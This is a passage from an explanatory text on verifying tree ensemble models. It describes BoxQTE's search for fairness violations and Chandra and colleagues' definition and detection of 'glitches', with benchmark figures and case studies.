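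Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on five datasets common in fairness research, using boosted ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3. They compared it with other methods in 25 settings. BoxQTE gave an exact result within ten minutes in all 25, taking 131 seconds on average, while the best of three versions of a method adapted from neural networks finished in nine of the settings.

Changing only the age could alter the prediction for 8.2% of all possible inputs to a model that predicts whether a bank's customers will open a deposit account. For the census model, the figure was 0.36% for age and zero for gender, and for a credit model it was 0.04% for age. That 0.04% still contained enough inputs for BoxQTE to produce 999,987 examples in 32 seconds, while the best of four existing testing programs found 1,930 in an hour.

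These percentages treat all possible inputs as equally likely, including combinations that no real person has. The share of real customers affected could therefore be higher, or lower if most of the affected inputs are unrealistic. Scaling is also a problem, because the number of boxes usually grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble and BoxQTE has to consider pairs of them. Results for 50 shallow trees are therefore weak evidence about ensembles of several hundred.

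### Glitches

In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for places where a model's output rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, as one feature increases slightly. They give the example of a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical applicant with 8.65. An admission threshold explains why two similar applicants can get different results, but not why the decision changes back.

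Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in only one feature, with x between the other two. The output at x must be higher than at both of the others or lower than at both. The magnitude of the glitch is:

the smaller of |f(x) − f(x⁻)| and |f(x) − f(x⁺)|, divided by the distance from x⁻ to x⁺

In the admissions example, with outputs of 0 and 1, the magnitude is 1 / 0.1 = 10.

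The top row of the nine-cell table also contains a glitch. As x₁ increases from just below 0.40 to 0.50, the score rises from 0.6 to 1.5 and then falls to 0.2. The smaller jump is 0.9 and the distance in x₁ is just over 0.1, so the glitch's magnitude is almost 9. The middle input can be the test point (0.45, 0.70). The certificate at that point is correct because all three scores are positive, but it does not rule out large swings in the score.

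Chandra and colleagues relate glitches to the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change. For the output to move by h and back, the input must move a distance of at least 2h/L, so a glitch's magnitude can't exceed L/2. This limit doesn't constrain tree ensembles, because their outputs jump at the thresholds and L is infinite. A model without glitches isn't necessarily robust. The output of a single stump never reverses direction, but a small change to an input near the threshold can still change the prediction.

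Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch of at least a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues adapted the integer program to search the whole input space for glitches, and a second version finds the largest one. Their tool usually handled ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth up to 8 within about an hour and a half. They found glitches in almost every published model they examined.

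They argue that glitches are a better sign of a faulty model than ordinary robustness violations. Using Chen and colleagues' verifier on a published engine misfire model, they found robustness violations near 258 of 2,200 test points. For 35 of these points, the nearby training data contained both classes, so a change in the prediction was to be expected. For 137, the nearby training points all had the same label. The other 86 had too few training points nearby to tell.

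Their second case was a model they trained to predict whether a breast lump is malignant. One input measures indentations in the outlines of the cells, which are usually a sign of malignancy. With the other features fixed at certain values, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again as this measurement increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, the search covers every possible combination of features, so such an anomaly may occur at values that no patient has.
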